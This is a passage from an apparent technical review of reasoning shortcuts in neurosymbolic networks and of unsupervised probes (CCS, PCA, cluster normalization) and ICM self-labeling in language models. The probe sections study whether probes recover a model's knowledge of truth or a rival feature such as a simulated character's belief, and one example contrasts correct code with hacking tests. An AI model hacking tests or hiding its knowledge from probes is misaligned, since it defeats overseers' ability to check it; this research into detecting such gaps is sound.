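The twelve empty answers are weaker evidence about optimization than they may seem. To read (1, 1) as (0, 2), a network must misread both digits, and the two errors must cancel. In the sum task, the networks misread about 1.6 percent of digits. If errors are independent and one in nine double errors cancels, we would expect about 0.4 shortcuts in 12,000 tests. When one digit is a zero, misreading the other is enough to produce a shortcut.

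Xu ran a more careful version of this comparison by simulating random errors at the rates at which each network confused particular digits. Of the simulated shortcuts, 99.9 percent occurred where the product was zero. The simulation produced 6.2 shortcuts per network, while the real networks averaged 9.4, so ordinary misreadings would produce about two-thirds of the observed rate. The excess appeared in all ten seeds. Xu attributes it to the lack of correction for digits next to a zero, but acknowledges that the experiment doesn't prove this.

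In another test, Xu changed the multiplication table so that 7 played the role of zero. All 33 shortcuts then occurred where the answer was 7 rather than 0, so the structure of the rule determined where the shortcuts occurred. It can't explain why there were only about a third as many as with the original table, since the two tables have the same structure. The difference probably comes from how easily the network confuses particular digits.

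The two architectures led to similar numbers of shortcuts. Even the version with two readers processed each image separately, so this doesn't mean that architecture is unimportant.

### How the definition changes the unexplained share

The number of shortcuts that symmetry fails to explain depends on which renamings count as symmetries. Xu shows this with CLE4EVR, a task about two rendered objects. The rule requires both objects to have the same color, shape and material. There are two colors, three shapes and two materials, so the rule has 12 solutions, which form 66 pairs. Each object also has one of three sizes, but size is not part of the rule.

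Takemura and colleagues' definition uses one renaming for all positions, so it assumes that every position has the same set of values. Colors and shapes are different sets of values. One way to apply the definition anyway is to number the values of each attribute and rename the numbers, which Xu calls padding. Exchanging 0 and 1 then exchanges red with blue, cube with star, and rubber with metal at once.

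The table gives the percentage of solution pairs that no allowed renaming connects.

| Allowed renamings | Without sizes | With sizes |
|---|---|---|
| One for each position | 0 | 0 |
| One for each kind of attribute | 0 | 44.86 |
| One for all positions, after padding | 90.91 | 99.07 |

The middle row changes when sizes are included because a shared renaming of sizes can't make two equal sizes different. This is a real restriction for a network that uses the same size detector for both objects. The padded result is an artifact. When Xu listed the shapes in a different order in the configuration file, a different shape became the one that couldn't be exchanged, although the percentage stayed the same. Xu doesn't claim that the counts Takemura and colleagues published are wrong, because it isn't known how they encoded the attributes.

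The same choice affects how one describes the errors of trained networks. Xu trained twenty networks on CLE4EVR's rule, using noisy artificial inputs to make errors frequent. On objects that matched, the networks made 20,223 concept errors that kept the answer correct. None of these errors is unexplained with one renaming for each position, but with padding, 88.5 percent are unexplained for networks that share their detectors between objects and 78.1 percent for networks that don't. Renamings connect all the solutions of this task, so no error of this kind could have been unexplained in the first case. The zero there is therefore a check on the calculations, not a finding about learning.

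For BDD-OIA, more than 99.6 percent of solution pairs remain unexplained for every action label, even under the most permissive definition, because changing "follow" is the only symmetry. Confusing a pedestrian with a red light also counts as unexplained. The percentage measures how many alternatives differ by more than a change of names, but not how likely a network is to learn them.

### Merging, swapping and avoiding the condition

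Networks often merge several concepts into one. On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues found that for some actions DeepProbLog gave every image the same combination of concepts, whatever was on the road. A network can get "stop" right every time by using a single combination that justifies stopping. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a network reads every pair of digits that sums to 10 as (8, 2). A network can do this only if it processes both images together, or at least treats the two positions differently.

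Another recurring error is swapping two labels. Networks have confused pedestrians with red lights, and exchanged 0 and 1 in van Krieken and colleagues' two-bit task. Swapping almost disappears with random pairs of ten digits. Xu's only shortcut in the sum task was reading a 2 and a 7 as a 7 and a 2.

A network can also satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never predicting P. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) tested this by replacing all labels for the digit 6 with the rule that if an image looks like a 9 after a half turn, it is a 6. The table shows how the networks classified images of sixes, as percentages over ten runs.

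| Method | Turned image not read as 9 | Upright image read as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| NeurASP | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 77.7 | 92.3 |

Without the rule, networks classified about two-thirds of the rotated sixes as nines. The semantic loss prevented this error, but the networks trained with it recognized none of the sixes.

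A small calculation suggests why (this is an original illustration, not a published result). Let p be the probability of P and q the probability of Q. The semantic loss for the rule is

−log[1 − p(1 − q)].

If P and Q have separate logits, gradient descent lowers the logit of P (1 − p)/q times as strongly as it raises the logit of Q. A network that has never seen a labeled six gives that class a very low probability. With p = 0.67 and q = 0.01, gradient descent lowers the logit of "9" 33 times as strongly as it raises the logit of "6". Either change would satisfy the rule, but these starting probabilities make the change the designers don't want much stronger.

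Takemura and Inoue's method represents the rules as a matrix and derives the loss from matrix operations. They argue that it works because its outputs are nearly binary, so the network can satisfy the rule only by recognizing the digit. But a definite "not 9" output also satisfies the rule. NeurASP similarly ties each output to a definite statement and still failed, so they conclude that this design isn't enough by itself. In other tests, their method recognized the missing digit less reliably, at 65.6 percent when the nines were unlabeled and 42.4 percent for sixes from USPS, another collection.

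### Reading each object separately

The simplest remedy is to process each object in a separate pass through the network. Marconato and colleagues tested this on training data that contained all combinations of concepts, keeping 30 runs per method that fit the answers almost perfectly. When the network processed all objects together, every run on three-bit parity learned a shortcut, as did 83 to 100 percent of runs on digit sums, depending on the method. With separate processing, no run learned a shortcut on either task.

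This remedy needs no labels, but it requires knowing where one object ends and the next begins, which is easy with two images of digits and harder with a street scene. It also doesn't compensate for missing combinations, since all the networks in the MNIST-EvenOdd table above already processed each digit separately.

### Adding tasks and rules

If a network is trained on two tasks that use the same concepts, a wrong labeling fits the data only if it gives the right answers on both. Marconato and colleagues tested this with only three pairs of digits. After training on sums alone, the concept score was 0.0 for all three methods. After training on products alone, it was between 37.6 and 78.1. After training on both, it was between 98.3 and 99.8. Training on both tasks requires a second set of answers, which is trivial to produce for digits but may not exist for a real task.

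On MNIST-Half, more rules don't always help. The training data contain the four sums discussed earlier, 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, which allow two wrong readings of 2, 3 and 4 besides the correct one. Takemura and Inoue added more sums step by step. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 already leaves only the correct reading. Single-digit accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

| Method | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
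|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LTN | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| NeurASP, general addition rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

In MNIST's test set, zeros and ones make up 41.2 percent of the digits from 0 to 4, and zeros alone make up 19.1 percent. We would therefore expect a score of 41 percent from networks that read 0 and 1 correctly and every 2, 3 and 4 incorrectly, as both wrong readings of the four sums do. A score of 19.1 percent fits a network that reads every image as a zero.

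The scores below 41 percent can't come from shortcuts, because any reading that satisfies the four sums gets the zeros and ones right. The methods with those scores failed to satisfy the rules. A failure of training or a problem with the setup explains these low scores better than Takemura and Inoue's conclusion that methods such as LTN and DeepProbLog have trouble escaping from shortcuts. The comparison may also be flawed, because in the example they print, the matrix method's rule for the sum 5 names the digits 2 and 3, which is close to giving the network the concept labels.

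### Concept labels, entropy and reconstruction

Marconato and colleagues tested three other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The first labels every 4 and every 9 in the training set. The second adds an entropy term that rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often, which discourages it from merging digits. This term needs no digit labels, but it assumes that the concepts are about equally common. The third is the reconstruction penalty from their theoretical analysis.

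The table shows concept scores in percent. The last row comes from Andolfi and Giunchiglia, who used labeled prototypes.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
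| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |
| One labeled image per digit, as prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |

None of the first three remedies was reliable on its own, and the best combination depended on the method. With LTN, adding the entropy term to the labels for 4 and 9 raised the score from 0.2 to 98.6. Since the entropy term provides no labels, this suggests that the labels for 4 and 9 already contained nearly all the missing information, but the networks didn't learn the right reading from them alone. Reconstruction alone didn't help, and it lowered LTN's answer score from 98.1 to 76.3 percent.

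On BDD-OIA, the entropy term raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 48.1 percent without lowering its answer score. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 percent, about the same as a network trained directly on the concepts, but lowered the answer score from 71.4 to 68.2 percent. Some of these labels are unreliable, since annotators often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent. The networks still merged the concepts for that action.

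Xu tried both kinds of remedy against the shortcuts that occur when the product is zero, and neither reduced them. With an entropy penalty there were 95 shortcuts, compared with 93 without it. With the digits labeled in a quarter of the zero-product pairs there were 101, compared with 94 without the labels. Xu attributes this to the networks already learning every digit well from the pairs without a zero, which leaves little for the remedies to improve.

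### Labeled prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia use one labeled image per concept as a reference point. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the list for a labeled image is that concept's prototype. If several images have the label, the method averages their lists. A new image gets a higher probability for concepts whose prototypes are closer. If its squared distances from the prototypes for 3 and 8 are 1 and 3, for example, and we ignore the other digits, its probability of being a 3 is

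e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.88.

The network then trains on the rule as usual. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show that each correction now depends both on how badly the prediction violates the rule and on which prototypes the image already resembles. In their example with a picture of a dog, the size of the correction is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.0005 for "shark". In an ordinary network, all three would be about 1. The network is therefore unlikely to label an image of a 4 as a 5 just because the sum allows it.

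Ten labeled images were enough to raise the concept score on MNIST-EvenOdd to at least 95 percent for all three methods. The labels alone don't explain this, because scores were between 39 and 55 percent when Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained ordinary networks on the same labeled images and more than 150 altered copies before adding the rule. On Kand-Logic, a task with colored geometric shapes, this simpler approach did almost as well as prototypes, and both scored at least 90 percent. The shapes in Kand-Logic look very much alike, so a few examples represent them well.

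The method depends on having a labeled example of each concept. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 percent to 65 percent when one concept had no labeled image, to 42 percent when two had none, and to 25 percent with no labels.

On BDD-OIA, prototypes helped much less. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labeled all 21 concepts in 126 images, for a total of 2,646 yes-or-no labels. The concept score rose from 8 to 16 percent, but it varied by 13 to 15 points between runs, so the gain is uncertain. But the networks merged concepts far less often. The paper's measure of merging, where 0 means none, fell from 0.82 to 0.35.

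Digits probably suit the method better because images of the same digit look alike. The network can group them fairly well without labels, and one labeled example is then enough to identify a whole group. The theory behind prototypes assumes that such groups exist. Street scenes with a pedestrian may have little else in common, so a few examples can't determine which other scenes belong with them.

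### Using disagreement as a warning

Andolfi and Giunchiglia mention an approach that informs the user when a network may be relying on a shortcut, but doesn't try to remove shortcuts. It comes from *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024). One way to carry it out is with an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task whose predictions are averaged.

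The four sums of MNIST-Half show how this works. Suppose we train three networks, and each learns a different one of the three admissible readings:

| True digit | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three networks get every training sum right. They agree about 0 and 1, which the sums determine, and disagree about the other digits. Averaging their predictions gives an image of a 2 a one-third probability of being each of 2, 3 and 4, which correctly reflects what the sums leave undetermined. The average also shows that labeling a 2, 3 or 4 would be most useful, since one such label identifies the correct network and a labeled 0 or 1 doesn't help.

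This warning requires training several networks, and it works only if they learn different readings. If every network learns the same wrong reading, their agreement looks like certainty. Training from different random starts may therefore not be enough, and the loss may need an extra term that rewards disagreement about concepts.

### Does training favor some readings?

Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that without concept labels the network has "nothing more than the loss" over the answers to guide it. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* likewise states that supervision gives no reason to prefer any of the readings that fit an answer. Both statements are right about the loss. If training were also unbiased, each admissible reading would be equally likely, and the experiments allow some rough tests of this.

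In van Krieken and colleagues' task, the network seems about equally likely to learn either labeling. It swapped 0 and 1 in 11 runs and labeled them correctly in 9. Swapping them changes neither the rule nor the answers, so little besides the appearance of the digits could favor one labeling.

Digit sums give a very different result. Roughly 5 × 10^78 readings fit all 100 pairs, and if they were equally likely, a network that processes both images together would almost never find the intended one. But about 17 percent of Marconato and colleagues' runs found it with the semantic loss, and about 3 percent with DeepProbLog, so training must strongly favor the intended reading over most of the others. One likely reason is that networks tend to give similar images similar labels, which makes it easier to read a 5 the same way next to every other digit than to change its meaning from pair to pair.

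The preference can also lead to a wrong solution. With sixes unlabeled, DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss all averaged 0.0 percent accuracy on sixes over ten runs, so practically every run avoided predicting "9" rather than learning the missing digit. The gradient calculation above gives a reason to expect this.

The evidence from MNIST-Half is harder to interpret. NeurASP averaged 41 percent over ten runs, so it practically never learned the correct reading of the four sums. If each run had chosen among the three readings with equal probability, the chance of never choosing the correct one would be (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 percent. But NeurASP's score was the same after the fifth sum had ruled out both wrong readings, so some of the runs with four sums may also have ended at a reading that breaks the rules. Those runs wouldn't show a preference among the readings that the rules allow.

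## Experiments that plant a rival feature in language-model probes

Any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies negation consistency, so researchers can test which labeling a probe learns by adding a conspicuous property to the text, such as an irrelevant word. They then compare the probe's answers with both that property and the truth. Most of this work responds to a 2022 result in which probes trained without labels often found the correct answers.

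### Probes that found the right answers

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense questions. They used six language models but left one out of the averages, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

They compared CCS with three other methods. The first prompts the language model directly and shifts the threshold so that each answer is given half the time. The second applies PCA to the differences between the two texts in each pair and uses the top direction. The third is logistic regression trained on the true labels, which shows roughly how well a linear probe could do. The table gives accuracy in percent.

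| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| PCA | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with true labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS also stayed accurate when the model's own answers got worse. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. They had hoped to make the model imitate false answers, but correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar text may have caused the drop.

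Probes also worked on datasets they hadn't been trained on. CCS probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent accuracy in the transfer tests. A probe that had learned some quirk of product reviews should have done much worse.

Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature in language models, mainly because PCA did nearly as well as CCS and because CCS often needed only a few contrast pairs. The second reason is slightly weaker than it looks, because the tests with few pairs used the prompt on which each model's direct answers were most accurate, and choosing that prompt requires true labels.

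If these methods work because truth is salient, they should fail when something else is more salient.

### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with T5, FLAN-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions), and Chinchilla (70 billion weights). For each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, and reported all 50 results.

In the first experiment, each text contained a film review and a label, "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word, which had nothing to do with the review.

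With Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were highly accurate on the original reviews, but their accuracy fell to about 50 percent once the words were added. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The CCS results had two peaks. Many probes matched the word on every review. The others didn't, but they didn't recover the sentiment either.

It isn't clear what those other probes learned. They may have learned a combination, such as "positive with Banana or negative with Shed". A probe that had learned this perfectly would score 50 percent on both sentiment and the word, the same as a probe that guesses.

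On DBpedia, a dataset where the model chooses between two topics for a text, some CCS probes learned the correct topic and others learned the planted word. PCA did well because the correct choice accounted for the most variance in the activations, followed by the planted word.

The two peaks probably arise because both labelings can bring the loss close to zero. As in Gao and Jiang's experiments with bags, training is unlikely to switch once it has settled on one of them. The starting weights can determine which labeling the network learns when the two features are closer in strength, but if one feature is much stronger, nearly all starting weights lead to it and the results have a single peak.

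Average accuracy doesn't show which labeling each probe learned. If half of the probes get every topic right and the other half follow the random word, the average is 75 percent, but no probe scores near that. Training many probes and keeping the one with the lowest loss helps only if the intended labeling has the lower loss, which CCS does not guarantee.

### A character's opinion

Few real datasets have random words at the end of each text, so Farquhar and colleagues next planted a more natural feature. They introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and wrote that "everyone agrees with her". Each prompt then stated whether Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and they chose her view at random.

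With Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, and this time the CCS results had only one peak. A single mention of her opinion was also enough with T5. With FLAN, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat the opinion several times to get a clear effect, and even then the CCS probes were split between the two labelings.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. Each text contains her verdict and then a second verdict, so a probe could get the same score by checking whether the two words match.

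In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice answering topic questions correctly except when the text was about a company. It explained that she avoided the word "company" because she was an anti-capitalist, but it never gave her opinion on the text being tested. Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which side of the probe meant "correct", so a probe that matched Alice's answers would score near zero on the texts about companies.

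Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla did so, while most of the rest answered correctly. PCA and k-means remained accurate. FLAN's probes also stayed accurate, on both companies and other topics. T5's probes did well on companies but got only about 60 percent on the other topics, with or without Alice's bias. Farquhar and colleagues infer that T5's probes had mostly learned to recognize companies, a rival feature that nobody had planted intentionally.

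Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and got a much better result. Most CCS probes were highly accurate, and none predicted Alice's opinion. PCA got every company question right, even though the accuracy of Mistral's direct answers to those questions fell from 96 to 39 percent when the prompt described her bias. Burns and colleagues had hoped that probes could recover correct answers the model didn't give, as this one did.

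Laurito and colleagues think model size is the most likely reason for the difference, because Alice's bias wasn't prominent in Mistral's activations and Chinchilla is ten times as large. If they are right, this problem could be worse in larger models, but comparing so few models can't separate the effects of size and training.

### What the planted features show

Farquhar and colleagues found that logistic regression trained on the true labels worked well throughout these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. The probes failed because training led them to another feature. This is direct evidence that a probe can learn a rival feature instead of the intended labeling when both fit the constraint.

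These experiments give little evidence of how often a probe learns a rival feature, because Farquhar and colleagues chose words and opinions that would stand out. With FLAN, they made the opinion more emphatic until it stood out. They also left out several of the datasets Burns and colleagues had used, some for legal reasons and others because CCS had already done poorly on them.

### Changes of prompt

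In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts a researcher might naturally write, with no planted feature. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt only asked whether an answer was true. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to read questions literally and avoid common myths, and the "professor" prompt presented the same instructions as if they had been given to a Professor Smith.

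With Chinchilla, the two longer prompts gave better results, especially for PCA and k-means, but the differences were less systematic with the other models. Laurito and colleagues found the TruthfulQA results too variable to interpret and thought many of the dataset's questions were ambiguous, so they also used CommonClaim, a collection of true and false statements. The table gives average accuracy with Mistral-7B, in percent.

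| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Logistic regression with true labels | 81 | 81 | 81 |

The supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the instructions may have made truth more prominent without adding information about it. This explanation is simpler than the one Laurito and colleagues suggest, which is that the prompt changes the quality of the knowledge itself. Either way, someone without labels couldn't tell which prompt was best.

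### Do CCS and PCA find the same thing?

The last experiment compared the answers of CCS and PCA. If two methods have accuracies a and b and make their errors independently, they should agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, which is 68 percent when both are 80 percent accurate. In every case tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would produce, so Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the consistency requirement contributes little.

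Independence is a low bar, though, because some questions are harder than others and could mislead both methods. Laurito and colleagues give a better reason to expect agreement. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, after normalization has made both averages zero. The variance of the difference, which PCA maximizes, is

Var(X − Y) = mean(X²) + mean(Y²) − 2 × mean(XY).

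The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which resembles the confidence that CCS rewards. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency.

PCA, however, can select a direction that often puts both texts of a pair on the same side, if the difference between their positions varies enough. Suppose that along one direction the two texts always have opposite positions of 1 and −1, and the variance of the difference is 4. Along another direction, each text is at 2 or −2 independently of its partner. The texts are then on the same side half the time, but the variance is 8, so PCA selects the second direction. CCS would penalize that direction for every pair on the same side.

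This difference can be larger at some tokens than at others. Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on Llama-2-7b, using activations either at the answer or at the period after it. PCA was usually about as accurate as CCS at the answer, but at the period PCA failed on three datasets where CCS did very well. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | PCA, top direction | PCA, a later direction | CCS, median of 30 starts |
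|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 56 | 94 (fourth) | 92 |
| Countries of cities | 51 | 97 (second) | 98 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 92 (second) | 93 |

Truth was therefore not the most salient feature here, but CCS still found it. This was probably because of CCS's consistency requirement, since PCA would otherwise have had the same information. That requirement can only rule out inconsistent features, though, and Alice's opinion was as consistent as the truth.

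CCS still tends to find salient directions, as Schouten and Bloem's tests of the confidence term suggested. When they trained probes on film reviews with that term alone, the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with PCA's top direction. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space of a layer in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

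### What contrast pairs remove

The case for CCS also depends on how contrast pairs are built. Burns and colleagues argue that the two texts in a pair are nearly identical, except that they end in different words and one is true and the other false. Both have the same topic, length and style, so these largely cancel when we subtract one text's activations from the other's. Normalization removes the average effect of the final word. If truth is most of what remains, it doesn't matter that thousands of other features would also satisfy the loss.

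This argument explains the good results on standard datasets better than the loss does. But the word "Banana" was also the same in both texts of a pair, and the probes still detected it.

For example, suppose that along some direction the "positive" text is 5 units above its "negative" partner when "Banana" follows, but only 1 unit above it when "Shed" follows. Normalization subtracts the average gap of 3, leaving a gap of 2 for every Banana pair and −2 for every Shed pair. A probe that reads this direction gives confident, opposite scores within each pair, but its answers depend only on the added word.

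The direction in this example represents a combination of the added word and the label, of the kind Laurito and colleagues describe. Normalizing over the whole dataset removes only the average value along that direction.

Another defense, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that there will be only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick the right one. If there were eight, three well-chosen questions with known answers could be enough to tell them apart. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Features that track what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

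I think a feature for what human experts believe would be the hardest to tell apart from the truth. The two would match on nearly every question people can answer, so labeled questions would hardly help separate them.

### Cluster normalization

Laurito and colleagues propose a remedy that follows directly from the Banana example. If the gap is 5 in one group of texts and 1 in the other, we can subtract each group's own average, which leaves 0 in both. Their method, cluster normalization, finds the groups without being told what distinguishes them:

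1. For each contrast pair, average the activations of the two texts.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages. The algorithm chooses the number of groups.
3. Within each group, normalize the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately.
4. Train a CCS or PCA probe on the result.

In principle, averaging each pair keeps normalization from removing the difference between true and false texts. Every pair contains one of each, so the average shouldn't show which is which. Suppose true texts are 1 unit above false ones. The "positive" text minus the "negative" text is then 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative reviews. If a group contains equal numbers of both, the average gap is 0 and normalization leaves the difference intact.

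The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on film reviews with Mistral-7B. Laurito and colleagues applied the clusters only during training and tested the probes with ordinary normalization, because a useful probe should also work on new data that doesn't fit the old clusters.

| Planted feature | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
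| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The gains with random words were similar across five other models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They were smaller for Alice's opinion, and with Phi-2 the clusters made the probes worse. Alice's opinion had less influence to begin with than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Only a few Mistral probes learned it, even though CCS accuracy averaged just 56 percent, so a probe can have low accuracy without having learned the planted feature. On the CommonClaim prompts, clustering didn't change any average by more than one point.

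The method works only if the rival feature divides the pairs into groups that a clustering algorithm can find. Two added words do this almost perfectly, but a feature that varies gradually, such as a text's formality, might not.

The groups must also be unrelated to the correct answers. If 90 percent of the reviews in a group are positive, the average gap in the example above is 0.8, and normalization shrinks the gap for positive reviews from 1 to 0.2. If all of them are positive, it shrinks the gap to 0. Very small groups could easily contain only one label. The algorithm allows groups of five, and five random reviews from a balanced dataset all have the same label about 6 percent of the time.

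With film reviews, clustering could remove the information the probe is supposed to find. Although the average of a pair can't show which text is true, it can show whether the review is positive, which determines the answer in this task. The good results suggest that clustering mostly didn't remove this information with Mistral. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the pair averages contain no information about the answer, and that this assumption needs more study.

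Clustering also can't remove a rival feature that, like truth, differs between the two texts in each pair. For example, a model may represent whether a text agrees with common beliefs. One text in a pair agrees and the other doesn't, so averaging the pair hides this difference just as it hides the difference in truth. Laurito and colleagues therefore don't claim to separate a model's knowledge from the beliefs of someone it simulates.

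### Rivals that nobody planted

Schouten and Bloem's results give some idea of how often PCA's top direction is not the one that best tracks truth in ordinary data. They report how well each of the top five directions predicts the correct answers on nine datasets, at both the answer and the period. In 7 of these 18 cases, a later direction did better than the top one. Some of the differences are small, and picking the best of several directions slightly favors the later ones, but in the three cases in the table above the difference was at least 38 points.

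As with SNLI, results on another of the nine datasets depended on the random start, even without a planted feature. With activations from the period token, the median CCS probe was 93 percent accurate, but the average was 82 percent and the worst of the 30 probes scored 48 percent. A minority had therefore learned something quite different from the rest.

These datasets aren't a random sample of the tasks people might want to use probes for, and the models are old or small. Chinchilla dates from 2022, and the newer models that Laurito and colleagues tested have fewer than ten billion weights. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues planted similar features in tests on Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, and again found that a salient rival lowers accuracy.

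Schouten and Bloem propose a warning sign that needs no labels. It ranks directions by how strongly the two texts in a pair vary in opposite ways. On datasets where CCS is reliable, the top direction stands out clearly. Where results vary between random starts, several directions have similar strengths. However, a clear top direction suggests only that the results are stable. Alice's opinion dominated Chinchilla's activations and gave consistent results across random starts, so it would probably have passed this test.

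## Tests in which language models label data themselves

A language model can also label the data itself, instead of only supplying activations to a probe. It receives no correct labels, but its earlier training on text affects which labels it gives a high probability.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues call their method internal coherence maximization (ICM). It uses a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, and searches for a labeling in which each label is easy to predict from all the others. To test one label, ICM puts the other examples and their labels in the prompt and checks how probable the model finds the remaining label. The mutual predictability of a labeling is

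P = sum over all examples of log(probability of its label, given the other labeled examples).

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each. If a claim and its reverse must get opposite labels, four labelings are possible. One rates honesty and hacking as more harmless, and another rates lying and correct code as more harmless. The labels within each of these two don't predict each other well. The other two labelings are exact opposites, which the CCS loss can hardly tell apart. ICM favors the one that rates honesty and correct code as more harmless, because the model already attaches meaning to "harmless" and "true".

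Mutual predictability has a trivial solution, which is to give every example the same label. Suppose 100 claims form 50 pairs of opposites. If the prompt marks all the other claims as true, the model might give "true" a probability of 0.99 each time, so P is about −1. A sensible labeling might get 0.8 for each label, which makes P about −22, so the trivial labeling scores higher.

ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for broken rules. Its score is

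U = αP − number of inconsistencies,

where α usually starts at 50. In this example, the penalty is too small. The trivial labeling breaks the rule in all 50 pairs, which the formula counts twice, so its score is about −150, compared with −1,116 for the sensible labeling. Wen and colleagues also found that maximizing the score alone left many inconsistencies, so ICM repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
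2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable.
3. If this breaks a rule, try the permitted labels for the conflicting pair and keep those with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T falls from 10 toward 0.01.

Step 4 comes from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad changes early to avoid getting stuck. With the published settings, ICM accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 with 61 percent probability in the first round and 2 percent in the thousandth.

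A consistency rule matters most when it excludes both trivial labelings, "all true" and "all false". The rule that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must get opposite labels excludes both. The rule that two different answers can't both be correct excludes only "all true". Without the rules, ICM almost always gave every example the same label on a dataset of comparisons, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

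### Results against human and true labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels. They used the model with 8 billion weights for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and the one with 70 billion for the other tasks. In Alpaca, the model judges which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
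|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the pretrained model | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| CCS probe | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Training on labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Training on ICM's labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Training on benchmark labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Training on one person's label per example | – | – | 65.5 |

Training on ICM's labels came within about one point of the accuracy of training on the benchmark labels. On Alpaca, where the test labels are majority votes of four people, it was more accurate than training on the human labels. ICM was also about 80 percent accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, as accurate as training on the true labels.

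Starting from eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately, so the search can recover from a bad start. Wen and colleagues also added random errors to correct labels until the labels were as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with these labels gave worse results than prompts with ICM's labels. ICM's errors probably fit how the model already represents the task, so they reduce its accuracy less but are also harder for it to detect.

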